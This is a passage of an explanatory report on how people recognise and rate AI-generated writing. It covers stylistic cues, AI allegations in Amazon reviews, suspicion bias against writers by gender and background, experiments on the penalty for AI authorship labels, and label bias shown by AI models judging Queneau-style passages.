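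Researchers have measured some differences in tone and grammar between AI and human text. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that AI text is more positive and uses more nouns made from verbs, such as "commitment" from "commit". Human text contains more phrases that express how sure the writer is. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI editing cut pronouns in people's essays by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The absence of "I" may therefore be a slight sign of AI editing in a personal essay today, although the use of "I" did not distinguish human from AI text in Jakesch and colleagues' profiles. Anyone can remove this sign by asking the model to write in the first person.

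Whether a tone seems artificial also depends on the setting. Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont and collected 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on articles they suspected of containing AI text. The students said that AI writing was neutral and unemotional, with a "refusal to commit to an opinion". The Wikipedia editors complained that it was promotional and "too enthusiastic". Both groups were describing text that didn't meet their own standards, since friends expect feeling in a conversation and editors expect neutrality in an encyclopedia.

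Over 90% of the students thought they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes, but they contradicted each other and occasionally themselves. One said that AI writing had both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Morgenstern and colleagues didn't check whether any of the suspected texts came from AI, so their study shows why people become suspicious but not how often they are right.

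### Odd metaphors, visual flaws and missing authors

On present evidence, strange imagery is a poor sign of AI authorship. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study took rare word pairs as a sign of AI, though these were more typical of human writers. The poetry readers in Porter and Machery's experiment seem to have made a similar mistake when they took difficult human poems for incoherent AI ones. Newer models may have changed this. James O'Sullivan, a commentator on the prize dispute quoted by Global Voices, counts deliberately strange pairings of verbs and nouns among the warning signs in the story, but allows that a person may have written it. No experiment seems to have tested whether odd metaphors distinguish current AI fiction from human fiction.

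Readers can also object to a metaphor without making any claim about AI. The novelist Marlon James mocked the story's line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", but he began, "Forget AI for a second". He objected to such a sentence winning a prize.

People look mainly at surfaces when judging pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that, in the portrait test described earlier, 69% of participants mentioned a painting-like appearance, 65% texture and 43% the eyes. Those participants were usually right, so at least some of the cues they noticed must have been real. Ha and colleagues' expert artists found that the same cues can fail with art, where a painting-like surface is normal and small mistakes are common.

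An obvious error is stronger evidence of machine authorship than a general impression. One Amazon customer complained about a colouring book in which a little figure on a tree stump looked like a carrot, with leaves growing out of its head. A human illustrator might draw that on purpose but is unlikely to draw it by accident.

Some readers look up the author. A supposed expert with no public history, or with an AI-generated portrait, may not exist, though new writers and people who value their privacy also leave few traces. Even a false identity is better evidence of dishonesty than of AI writing, because a person can write under an invented name and a real author can publish a chatbot's text. Still, readers can check an author's background without having to judge the prose, which is an advantage over relying on style.

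### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Experiments that ask people to look for AI cannot show how often they suspect it unprompted. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in February and March 2026. The books came from three categories about AI, two on other technical subjects and three on non-technical subjects. Dibia concentrated on the 863 reviews with one to three stars. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each from 1 to 10 for how prominently it alleged that AI had written the book, and a score of 5 or more counted as an allegation. Dibia also scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on whether 49 of them made an allegation.

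| Category | Low-star reviews | Allegations of AI authorship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

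All 13 allegations behind the 35.1% for books on generative AI were about three titles, and nine were about one of them, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*. Without that book, the share falls to 4 of 19, or 21%. The overall 4.4% describes the most visible criticism of each book, not the views of Amazon's customers in general, because Dibia collected extra one-star reviews and took those that other customers had voted most helpful.

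Books about AI may attract more suspicion because AI wrote more of them. Self-published books drew more suspicion than those from established publishers, which fits this explanation if self-publishers use AI more. But the subject may also make readers think of AI. Dibia tested this by looking only at reviews that complained strongly of shallow content. In the AI categories, 13.0% of these also alleged AI authorship, compared with 7.0% in the other technical categories and 4.4% in the non-technical ones. The books also differed in age, publisher and readership, so the subject may not account for the whole gap.

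It is unclear whether technical subjects in general make people more likely to suspect AI. Many of the technical books were older, and when Dibia compared only books published since 2023, the share of allegations for technical books outside AI rose to 7.2%, against 2.9% for non-technical books and 9.3% for books on AI. The 7.2% figure comes from just eleven books.

Dibia then had two AI models sort the allegations by the main evidence that the reviewer gave. Two turned out not to allege AI authorship at all. One of these dated from November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and had speculated about a ghostwriter. That left 36:

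| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |

From these reviews, Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. Ambient suspicion is an isolated accusation that uses "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic or repetitive writing. In the clearest examples, a reviewer in 2024 wrote of a 2018 book that "most of this book is either AI generated", and another in 2025 thought that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both were false alarms, because chatbots of that kind did not exist when the books came out. Two cases can't establish a false-alarm rate, but they show that a book's style can convince a reader that AI wrote it when it didn't.

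A suspicion is corroborated when several reviewers independently accuse the same book of being AI-written and give concrete evidence. Eight books drew two or more accusations, but only four also had evidence such as AI-generated images or an author whom reviewers could not trace. Agreement alone is not enough, since several people may dislike the same dull prose and blame AI for it. An established publisher's guide to a computer security exam drew four accusations. Such guides follow the published list of exam topics, so they tend to be formulaic even when people write them.

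The number of accusers matters less if they have read each other's comments, as Amazon customers can. On Wikipedia, for example, accusations can come to depend on other people's opinions. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, about 80% of the reasons editors gave for suspecting AI in December 2025 were features of the text. By September 2026 fewer than 20% were, and most were references to an outside authority, usually a noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI articles. A bare link to that noticeboard shows that someone has raised a concern but adds no new evidence.

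Many of the Amazon accusations are complaints about quality. Complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were much more common in reviews that alleged AI authorship than in other critical reviews, while complaints about matters such as misleading titles were less common. One reviewer found a security guide badly written and guessed that the cause was AI, poor editing or an author whose first language was not English.

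Calling something AI can also be a way to dismiss its author. Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students a short exchange about ghosting (ending contact with someone without explanation). One person says it is never acceptable, a second says some situations are complicated, and the first replies, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought dashes or sentence structure had prompted the remark. Others said the first person wanted to shut down the discussion. If they are right, evidence about who wrote the reply would not address the reason for the remark.

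The accusations had no visible effect on the books' sales positions. Books with at least one allegation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, against 7.0 for the others, and *The ChatGPT Millionaire* still averaged 4.1 stars. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so the data would exclude any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller list.

### Whom readers suspect

Readers usually know something about an author besides the text, and that may affect whom they accuse. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested this in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*. They showed American participants four profiles of invented freelance writers, each with a name, a photograph and a sample press release of 300 to 400 words, and told them that the freelancers might have used AI. Participants then rated how likely it was that AI had generated the writing, how good the writing was and how likely they were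 to hire the freelancer.

People had written all the press releases, so every suspicion was mistaken. To provoke more suspicion, the researchers rewrote three sentences in half the texts with wordier phrasing and rarer words, changing "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers", for example. Each participant saw two freelancers from each of two social groups, one with an unaltered text and one with an altered text.

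| Experiment | Participants | Share suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, white American 35.1% |

The gender difference was statistically significant, but it came from the altered texts. Men and women drew about the same suspicion when the writing was plain. The racial difference was small enough to be due to chance. The nationality difference was significant in a simple comparison but disappeared when the researchers took writing style into account. This may partly be a result of the statistical method, because a model that lets the effect of nationality vary with style can end up testing it on only half the texts. Still, the evidence for the gender and nationality differences is weak. With three comparisons, a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.017,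 and the simple comparisons gave 0.037 for gender and 0.029 for nationality.

The results also don't show why participants suspected some groups more than others. Participants may have thought that men and East Asian people were keener on technology, or that a person with an East Asian name needed help with English. Kadoma and colleagues had expected more suspicion of white men than of white women or Black men, reasoning that people associate white men with technology. Only the comparison with women supported this prediction.

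The effect of suspicion was much clearer. Freelancers whom participants did not suspect received hiring scores of about 70 to 80 out of 100, while those they firmly suspected received about 40. Ratings of the writing fell too. Kadoma and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in how steeply the scores fell, so suspicion seemed to harm each group about equally. A group suspected more often would still be harmed more often. If suspicion caused the whole drop of roughly 35 points, a seven-point difference in suspicion would lower the more suspected group's average hiring score by about two and a half points.

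Suspicion probably didn't cause the whole drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign participants to suspect AI, and some may have suspected it because they already disliked the writing, as Amazon reviewers often seem to do. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical. An experiment that randomly told participants which freelancers had used AI would give a better estimate of the damage.

### Unfamiliar English and formal schooling

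Many writers fear that readers will mistake their variety of English, or the formal style they learned at school, for AI. A Global Voices essay raises this concern for the Caribbean, where it says people often follow long, winding trains of thought before they reach the point. It quotes O'Sullivan's warning that accusations based on style will harm writers whose prose resembles AI text. The essay adds academics, people who write in a second language, and lovers of ornate prose to those at risk.

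The features people associate with AI writing could plausibly lead them to suspect some human writers because of their background. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments treated grammatical problems, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, though all three were more common in profiles written by people. A second-language writer may make more errors, someone with a formal education may use longer words, and a phrase that is ordinary in Trinidad may look unusual to an American. Kadoma and colleagues' altered texts also drew more suspicion than the plain ones, especially in the experiments on race and nationality, although their rare words came mainly from a thesaurus.

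The case for formal style is stronger because AI editing makes essays more formal and less personal, so a reader who uses formality as a cue may be right more often than chance overall. The mistakes would still fall mainly on people who write formally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of AI essays are formal, along with 10% of essays by most people and 60% by people whose schools taught a formal style. A reader who suspects every formal essay would catch most of the AI ones, but would be six times as likely to wrongly accuse a formally taught writer as anyone else. Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers.

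The closest evidence from real judgments comes from scientific publishing. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) analysed almost 80,000 peer reviews from ICLR, a large computer science conference. Reviewers criticised the clarity of papers more if the authors worked in countries where English is less widely spoken, and this changed little after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers then interviewed 14 conference participants. According to Stanford HAI's *How language bias persists in scientific publishing despite AI tools*, reviewers may now infer an author's country of origin from signs of AI use. If so, even when AI removes the errors that once marked an author as foreign, the style it leaves can lead reviewers to the same conclusion.

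This is evidence of bias against authors from certain countries, but not quite of false alarms, because some of those authors probably did use AI to improve their English. A reviewer who noticed would have been right about the AI use, even if they judged the science unfairly. The clearest report of a possible false alarm is a single anecdote. In *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem*, Kucirkova, a professor at a Norwegian university, recalls a reviewer's comment that the writing "did not sound like a human". False alarms by software are better documented. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that older AI detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers, but human readers may not make the same mistakes.

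Kadoma and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing the argument about language with human readers, but it varied only the apparent author's name and photograph on the same American-style press release. To test the argument directly, researchers would need texts that people from Trinidad, Nigeria, India and elsewhere had written without AI, with the authors' names hidden. They could then compare false-alarm rates for each variety of English, among readers who know it and readers who do not.

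Human writing could also resemble AI writing because both follow the same formula. Lina Abushouk, a critic quoted by Global Voices, argues that publishers and prize judges have long rewarded a recognisable formula for postcolonial fiction, with dense atmosphere and images of poverty and endurance. AI models learned that formula from published books. A story by a person who follows it to please judges will therefore resemble one by a chatbot asked for a Caribbean story, and a reader cannot tell them apart by style alone.

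Some people change how they write to avoid suspicion. Morgenstern and colleagues say they became nervous about every dash and every list of three while writing their own paper. Global Voices repeats a second-hand account of a secondary school student in Trinidad whose school runs assignments through an AI detector. The detector flagged her best work as AI-generated, so she began making deliberate errors and lost marks for them.

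## How a label changes the rating of the same work

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) gives the full results of the sixteen experiments mentioned earlier. The researchers randomly varied who 27,491 readers thought had written a text. They registered their plan for each experiment in advance, which left them less room to pick the analysis that looked most striking.

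Americans recruited online each read one short piece, which ChatGPT had written in every experiment but the last. Some participants read that the author was ChatGPT or, in later experiments, "an advanced AI model". The others read that it was by "a poet" in the first experiment and by "a participant in a prior study" in the rest. Unlike the label in the Queneau experiment, neither of these descriptions named a celebrated author. Participants rated the piece's creativity, its quality and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7 or, in later experiments, its overall appeal.

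The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross. A piece that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points, which is a small difference to any one reader but could decide a close competition. The figure compares ratings of the same text under two labels, so it doesn't measure how well AI writes, as Raj stressed in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

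Most of the experiments also tried to make the penalty larger or smaller.

| Experiments | What the researchers varied or measured | Participants | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a to 1e | Perspective, poem or prose, emotion, kind of character | 13,099 | No change that held up across experiments |
| 2 | Judging artistry or objective quality | 3,590 | No change |
| 3a to 3e | Information about AI, human-like descriptions of it | 6,006 | Larger for a humanised AI in one experiment only |
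| 4a and 4b | Mixed feelings about the piece | 1,703 | Appeal fell, but feelings were no more mixed |
| 5a to 5c | A person working with AI | 3,093 | About as large as for AI alone |

### Changes that did not last

Raj and colleagues first expected people to mind AI authorship more when a text seemed more human. In March 2023 they tested this with six poems about impermanence, regret and memory, in first-person and third-person versions that were otherwise almost identical. The AI label lowered ratings of quality and enjoyment by 0.14 standard deviations and ratings of creativity by 0.18. Most of the drop in enjoyment came from the first-person poems. But when they tested prose by the newer GPT-4, the label lowered enjoyment only slightly more for the first-person version than for the third-person one, a difference that could be due to chance. The drops in quality and creativity ratings were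 no larger for the first-person version.

The researchers next changed the characters. Stories about aliens received a smaller penalty than stories about people, at least for creativity and enjoyment, which fitted the theory. The researchers then rewrote the stories, added robots and repeated the experiment with 3,510 people. This time stories about aliens had no advantage, and stories about animals lost more in ratings of creativity and quality than stories about people, the opposite of what the theory predicted. With several kinds of character and three ratings in each experiment, a few differences will look significant by chance, so a pattern that changes direction when the experiment is repeated deserves little weight.

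Participants who judged a piece's artistry penalised work labelled as AI about as much as those who judged its objective quality and coherence. Reading an article beforehand about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities didn't reduce the penalty, and neither did being given plain facts about the AI.

In experiment 3c, Raj and colleagues gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait, and the penalty for the AI label grew. Without these details, the label had no significant effect on appeal, so 3c came closest of the sixteen experiments to a null result. But that comparison used only about half of the 864 participants, so it could easily have missed a small penalty. Two repeats, one with even more human language, found the usual penalty and no extra effect of humanising the AI. A later experiment on mixed feelings had the same result.

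Experiment 1b, which compared poems with prose, and happy texts with sad and neutral ones, also gave weak results. The AI label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality.

A clearer null result comes from a study that is not among the sixteen. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, the first version of this research, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) showed 1,383 people factual or fictional stories by ChatGPT about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. The AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of either kind of story. The researchers concluded at the time that people were generally open to AI content and objected mainly to first-person poems.

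They later left this experiment out of their average because it included non-fiction. That reason doesn't apply to the fictional half, which showed no penalty either. Including it would make little difference to the average, though, since it would add only about 5% more participants.

### When a person works with AI

In these experiments, readers did not accept a story more easily when told that a person had stayed in charge. In Experiment 3b, readers were told that some pieces were the work of a person who used AI as a tool, and that others were the work of an AI tool. Both kinds appealed to them less than a piece by a person alone, and the order of the partners made no clear difference. Experiment 5a had much the same result.

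The final experiment replaced ChatGPT's writing with five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. Compared with readers who thought a person alone had written their story, those who thought an AI model had written it rated its appeal 0.393 points lower, and those who thought a person had used an AI model rated it 0.390 points lower. Most or all of the stories were written before ChatGPT was released, so the penalty doesn't depend on hidden weaknesses in ChatGPT's prose.

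"Using an AI model" is a vague description, and readers may have imagined that the AI did most of the work. Sharing authorship with anyone might also lower a story's standing. Raj and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations because they had no group that believed two people had written the story. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* compared creators who used AI with a pair of human collaborators. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, although people judged the creators who used AI more harshly.

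### Authenticity as an explanation

Raj and colleagues also asked why the ratings fell. In various experiments, participants said how human, authentic or meaningful the piece seemed, how much effort had gone into it, and how well its author understood human feelings. The researchers analysed the answers with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the label into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

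Here a is the AI label's effect on a perception such as authenticity, and b is the difference in rating associated with one more point of authenticity among people who saw the same label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI label lowers perceived authenticity by 0.8 points and that each point of authenticity is associated with 0.4 more points of enjoyment. The route through authenticity then accounts for a fall in enjoyment of 0.32 points (0.8 × 0.4). If enjoyment fell by 0.35 points in total, the direct effect would be the remaining 0.03.

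Perceived authenticity was the most consistent mediator. In nearly every analysis, the label had no significant remaining effect once the researchers accounted for authenticity. In experiment 1d, authenticity explained the fall in quality and enjoyment ratings but only part of the fall in creativity ratings. Readers' feeling that AI threatened their identity did not explain the penalty in either experiment that measured it.

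This does not show that lost authenticity causes the lower ratings. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign people's sense of authenticity, so the link between authenticity and ratings (b) is only a correlation. Someone may call a story inauthentic because it bored them. A general dislike of AI could also lower both the authenticity answer and the rating.

Several other measures passed the same test. In experiment 1c, taking any one of humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity or effort into account could remove the whole penalty. Five separate causes can't each be responsible for all of it, so these answers probably overlap and may largely reflect one overall impression. In 1d, taking effort into account even turned the penalty into a bonus.

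Raj and colleagues reply that authenticity was still associated with higher ratings when they held the other measures constant. That helps address the overlap between the measures, but a bored reader could produce the same result. A better test would change how authentic a story seemed while keeping the named author the same, for instance by randomly adding a true account of the experience behind it.

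### Paintings, music and earlier stories

In 2023, Bellaiche and colleagues randomly labeled AI-made paintings as "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings labeled "human-created" higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth.

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) summarizes experiments on visual art in which people tended to prefer the AI pictures when nothing was labelled. When researchers changed only the label on a picture, people rated it lower on qualities such as authenticity, novelty and meaning if it was labelled as AI work. These results are compatible because only the second measures the effect of believing that AI made a picture. The paper also cites an experiment that found both results for poems.

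*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports in its subtitle that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. That belief could cause the love or result from it.

For music, the label seems to matter more when it contradicts expectations. Shank and colleagues (2023) first found that listeners gave lower ratings to excerpts they guessed AI had composed, which leaves the same doubt about cause and effect. The researchers then randomly told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed some electronic music, and found no difference in how much they liked it. With classical music, listeners liked the pieces less when told that AI had composed them. The researchers suspected that electronic music already sounded like something a machine might compose.

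Before ChatGPT existed, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) tried the same approach on fiction, crediting human-written stories to AI so that any difference had to come from the supposed author. In a May 2023 study of 260 American adults, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better*, people enjoyed the same script more when they thought a person had written it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which the AI label lowered ratings whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story.

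### Swapping the labels

Besides the guessing test described earlier, Zhu and colleagues asked online workers to choose the better of a human and an AI version of each introduction, summary or persuasive paragraph. The versions had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The AI versions came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. The table gives the share who chose the text a person actually wrote.

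| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI texts in all three tasks. With correct labels, they clearly preferred the human texts. When the labels were swapped, more than two thirds chose the AI text, now labelled "Human Generated", and for summaries more than three quarters did. Relabelling an AI text as human raised the share who chose it by 32 to 37 percentage points, depending on the task, and results were similar across the three models.

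This figure looks far larger than the 6.2% in Raj and colleagues' experiments, but the two measure different things. Zhu and colleagues' workers had to choose, so anyone who thought two summaries were equally good could use the label to break the tie. Even a very slight preference for human work can then move a large share of the choices. The workers also saw both labels together and could probably guess what the experiment was about, while Raj and colleagues' participants each saw one label on one text. None of Zhu and colleagues' texts was a story or a poem, which suggests that the preference for human authors isn't limited to art.

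The best-known experiment with false labels on fiction is *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. None of its 2,587 participants rated a story first and learned its author afterwards, and 905 of them took part in separate guessing experiments, where they did no better than chance. It would therefore be wrong to summarise the study as showing that over 2,500 readers preferred ChatGPT's stories until they learned who had written them.

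The other 1,682 participants rated the stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Each was told either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and for some this was false.

Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories they thought a person had written. The two effects add up, and ChatGPT stories presented as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

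The effect of the label is better supported than the advantage of ChatGPT's writing. Readers of the same story saw different labels, so the choice of stories can't explain the label's effect. ChatGPT's advantage comes from a comparison of only three stories from each side, and three better human stories might have reversed it.

### Editing and drafting

Most of these labels credited a work entirely to a person or entirely to AI, but many writers use AI for only part of the work. For *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories from online workers. Some workers wrote alone, some wrote a draft and let ChatGPT polish it, and some let ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the changes. Another 786 people each rated six of these pieces from one to five stars. The researchers truthfully told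 about half of these raters how the pieces had been written.

Knowing that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered raters' scores for both essays and stories. When they knew it had only edited the text, their scores fell for stories but not significantly for essays. Knowing that the writer had worked alone made no visible difference. The results were similar when raters decided whether to shortlist a writer for a bonus.

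The amount of AI use seems to matter when the label describes it. This doesn't contradict Raj and colleagues, whose label left readers to guess what the AI had done. Li and colleagues suggest that raters give less credit when they think the writer made less effort, or expect more of a text when they know the writer had help.

Disclosure also made raters disagree more about some pieces, especially essays that ChatGPT had drafted and stories it had edited. An author who discloses AI use may therefore get a less predictable score as well as a lower one.

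In a competition, a piece's rank matters more than its score. Disclosure significantly reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted essays in the top 10% and top 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that these essays had further to fall because ChatGPT's drafts had done especially well in a form where clear structure counts for a lot. The ranking of stories barely changed, because disclosure lowered the ratings of edited and drafted stories alike.

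The experiment can't show whether using ChatGPT helped the writers, because they chose their own method, partly based on what each paid. Those who let ChatGPT write the draft may have differed from those who wrote alone. The ChatGPT-drafted pieces did receive higher ratings than those written alone, and Li and colleagues note that they might still do so after disclosure, which can lower a rating by a few tenths of a star.

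### What readers will pay

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story poorly, so Abel and Johnson tested whether people would also give up less money or time for a story they thought AI had written. In December 2024, they told 654 Americans about the author Jason Brown and then gave them a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half believed Brown had written it, while the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

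The story was about a professor struggling to finish a novel while students turned to AI. It broke off as he began to answer a student's email. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid that price and read the ending. Under this rule, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them, because a higher offer could leave them paying too much and a lower one could make them miss an ending they would gladly have paid for.

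Participants who knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, with the largest drops in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the money they offered differed by only 0.2 cents on average, and the work they offered by about two seconds. They spent roughly 2% less time on the story, which could also be due to chance.

About 62% of participants said that a different author would not have changed their offer, while 37% said they would pay more for a human story and 1.5% said they would pay more for an AI one. Among the 37%, those who thought ChatGPT wrote the story rated it half a standard deviation lower and read it a little faster than those who thought Brown wrote it, but the two groups offered about the same amount of money and work for the ending.

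Abel and Johnson conclude that the bias in ratings may not carry over into what people do, but their experiment was probably too small to show this for offers of money. In their data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations should lower the offer by only about 1.3 cents. The published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. The result does rule out a large drop in what people would pay for this ending.

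Abel and Johnson's result also concerns people who were already halfway through a story and may have wanted to know what happened. They acknowledge that the same people might never have started a story labeled as AI-written. Their participants also paid in private, whereas a buyer in a bookshop may want others to see them support a human author. In one sign of less careful reading, participants who knew about ChatGPT were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had spoken a certain line.

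Raj and colleagues included a smaller test of behaviour in experiment 3c, where participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label had no significant effect on how many did, but it hadn't significantly lowered appeal in that experiment either, so the result adds little evidence.

Sales figures alone don't show whether an AI label puts buyers off. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-written ones. Buyers may have noticed or suspected AI, but they may also have disliked the books for other reasons, or never have come across them because their authors did little to promote them. To measure the label's effect on revenue, a bookseller would have to vary the label on the same book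 at random and compare the sales.

### When the penalty is larger or smaller

Nobody can yet rank paintings, music and fiction by how much an AI label lowers their ratings, because the experiments used different scales, labels and supposed authors. Comparisons within single projects are more useful. Shank and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on the kind of music, while Raj and colleagues found no clear difference between poems and prose.

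The purpose of the work may matter more. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) studied advertising and other persuasive writing. They concluded that people favour content they think a human expert made, and do not mark down content for being AI-made. A bonus for human work would produce the same gap between the two labels as a penalty for AI work. Raj and colleagues can't tell the two apart because their experiments had no group that saw the text without an author label.

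Li and colleagues did include a group that saw no label. Compared with that group, raters who learned about the AI gave AI-drafted work lower scores, but raters who learned that a person had written alone did not give noticeably higher ones. For stories and essays, the evidence therefore favours a real penalty for using AI. The two studies may differ because Zhang and Gosline's readers were comparing AI with experts, while Li and colleagues' were comparing it with ordinary online workers. But raters who see no label may assume that a person wrote the piece, in which case telling them so would not change their scores.

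People's attitudes to AI seem to make some difference to how they judge labelled work. In *Bot or not*, readers with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label. Todasco and Cesare (2026) found a similar pattern in *Know Your Author* when they looked at whether people would recommend a story, although their small experiment found no reliable effect of the label itself. For visual art, Abel and Johnson cite evidence that the bias is stronger among people who see creativity as distinctively human.

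Familiarity with AI predicts less reliably who will rate work lower because of an AI label. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for ChatGPT's drafts came mainly from raters who knew ChatGPT less well, but the penalty for edited stories came mainly from those who knew it better. Neither Raj and colleagues nor Abel and Johnson found a consistent effect of familiarity, age, sex or other personal details.

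Li and colleagues also report that people confident in their own writing were more likely to mark down AI-assisted work, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. For essays that ChatGPT had drafted, confident raters took off 0.32 stars and less confident raters took off 0.23, with widely overlapping margins of error.

The penalty has not obviously shrunk since 2023. Raj and colleagues kept finding it from March 2023 to June 2024, and Abel and Johnson found it again in December 2024. Abel and Johnson's figure of 0.28 standard deviations is larger than the 0.14 to 0.18 for the poems of March 2023, but that doesn't show that the penalty has grown. They compared ChatGPT with an acclaimed author rather than an unnamed poet, and they combined seven ratings into one score, which averages out some noise and can make the same effect look larger.

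In the first version of their paper, Raj and colleagues thought the penalty might fade as people got used to AI, because those who knew such tools well seemed to mind AI-written first-person poems less. The later experiments did not support this, but they ended in June 2024. Testing whether the penalty fades over time would require showing the same texts and labels to a new group of readers each year. Even then, "ChatGPT" would refer to a much more capable writer in 2026 than in 2023, so ratings could change because readers expect something different of AI as well as because they feel differently about it.

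## What happens when AI models judge authorship

AI models also judge the same text differently when its label changes. In the experiment with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, labels affected the models' choices more than they affected people's. Haverals and Martin asked 556 people and 13 AI models to choose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched a named style. Each person judged five of the thirty pairs, while each model judged every pair three times under each set of labels.

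| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Bias (swapped minus correct) | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The models' bias was 2.5 times as large as people's. Compared with the results without labels, correct labels lowered people's preference for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. Among the models, the drop was 19.6 points and the rise 14.7. These figures don't distinguish a dislike of AI work from a respect for human work, because every labelled pair carried both labels. People took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them, so some may have used the labels as a shortcut.

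All 13 models leaned towards the human label more than people did on average. People scored 0.28 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. The models' scores ranged from 0.40 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In a second study, Haverals and Martin checked whether the result was specific to GPT-4's writing. They had 14 models (the original 13 and GPT-4) each write all thirty styles, then had every model judge every AI passage against Queneau's. Over 17,596 judgements, the models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a bias of 25.8 points between the two labelled conditions. The bias varied widely between pairings of judge and writer, from 70 points to −6.7, where the judge slightly favoured the AI label.

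### How much Queneau's name mattered

The human label in the main experiment named Queneau, so judges may have been deferring to his reputation. Haverals and Martin also told the models, in every condition, that the passages were versions of a story by Queneau. Their repeat tests used other labels, with only the models as judges.

| Labels | Correct | Swapped | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau and GPT-4 | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
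| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| "A human" and "an award-winning AI" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

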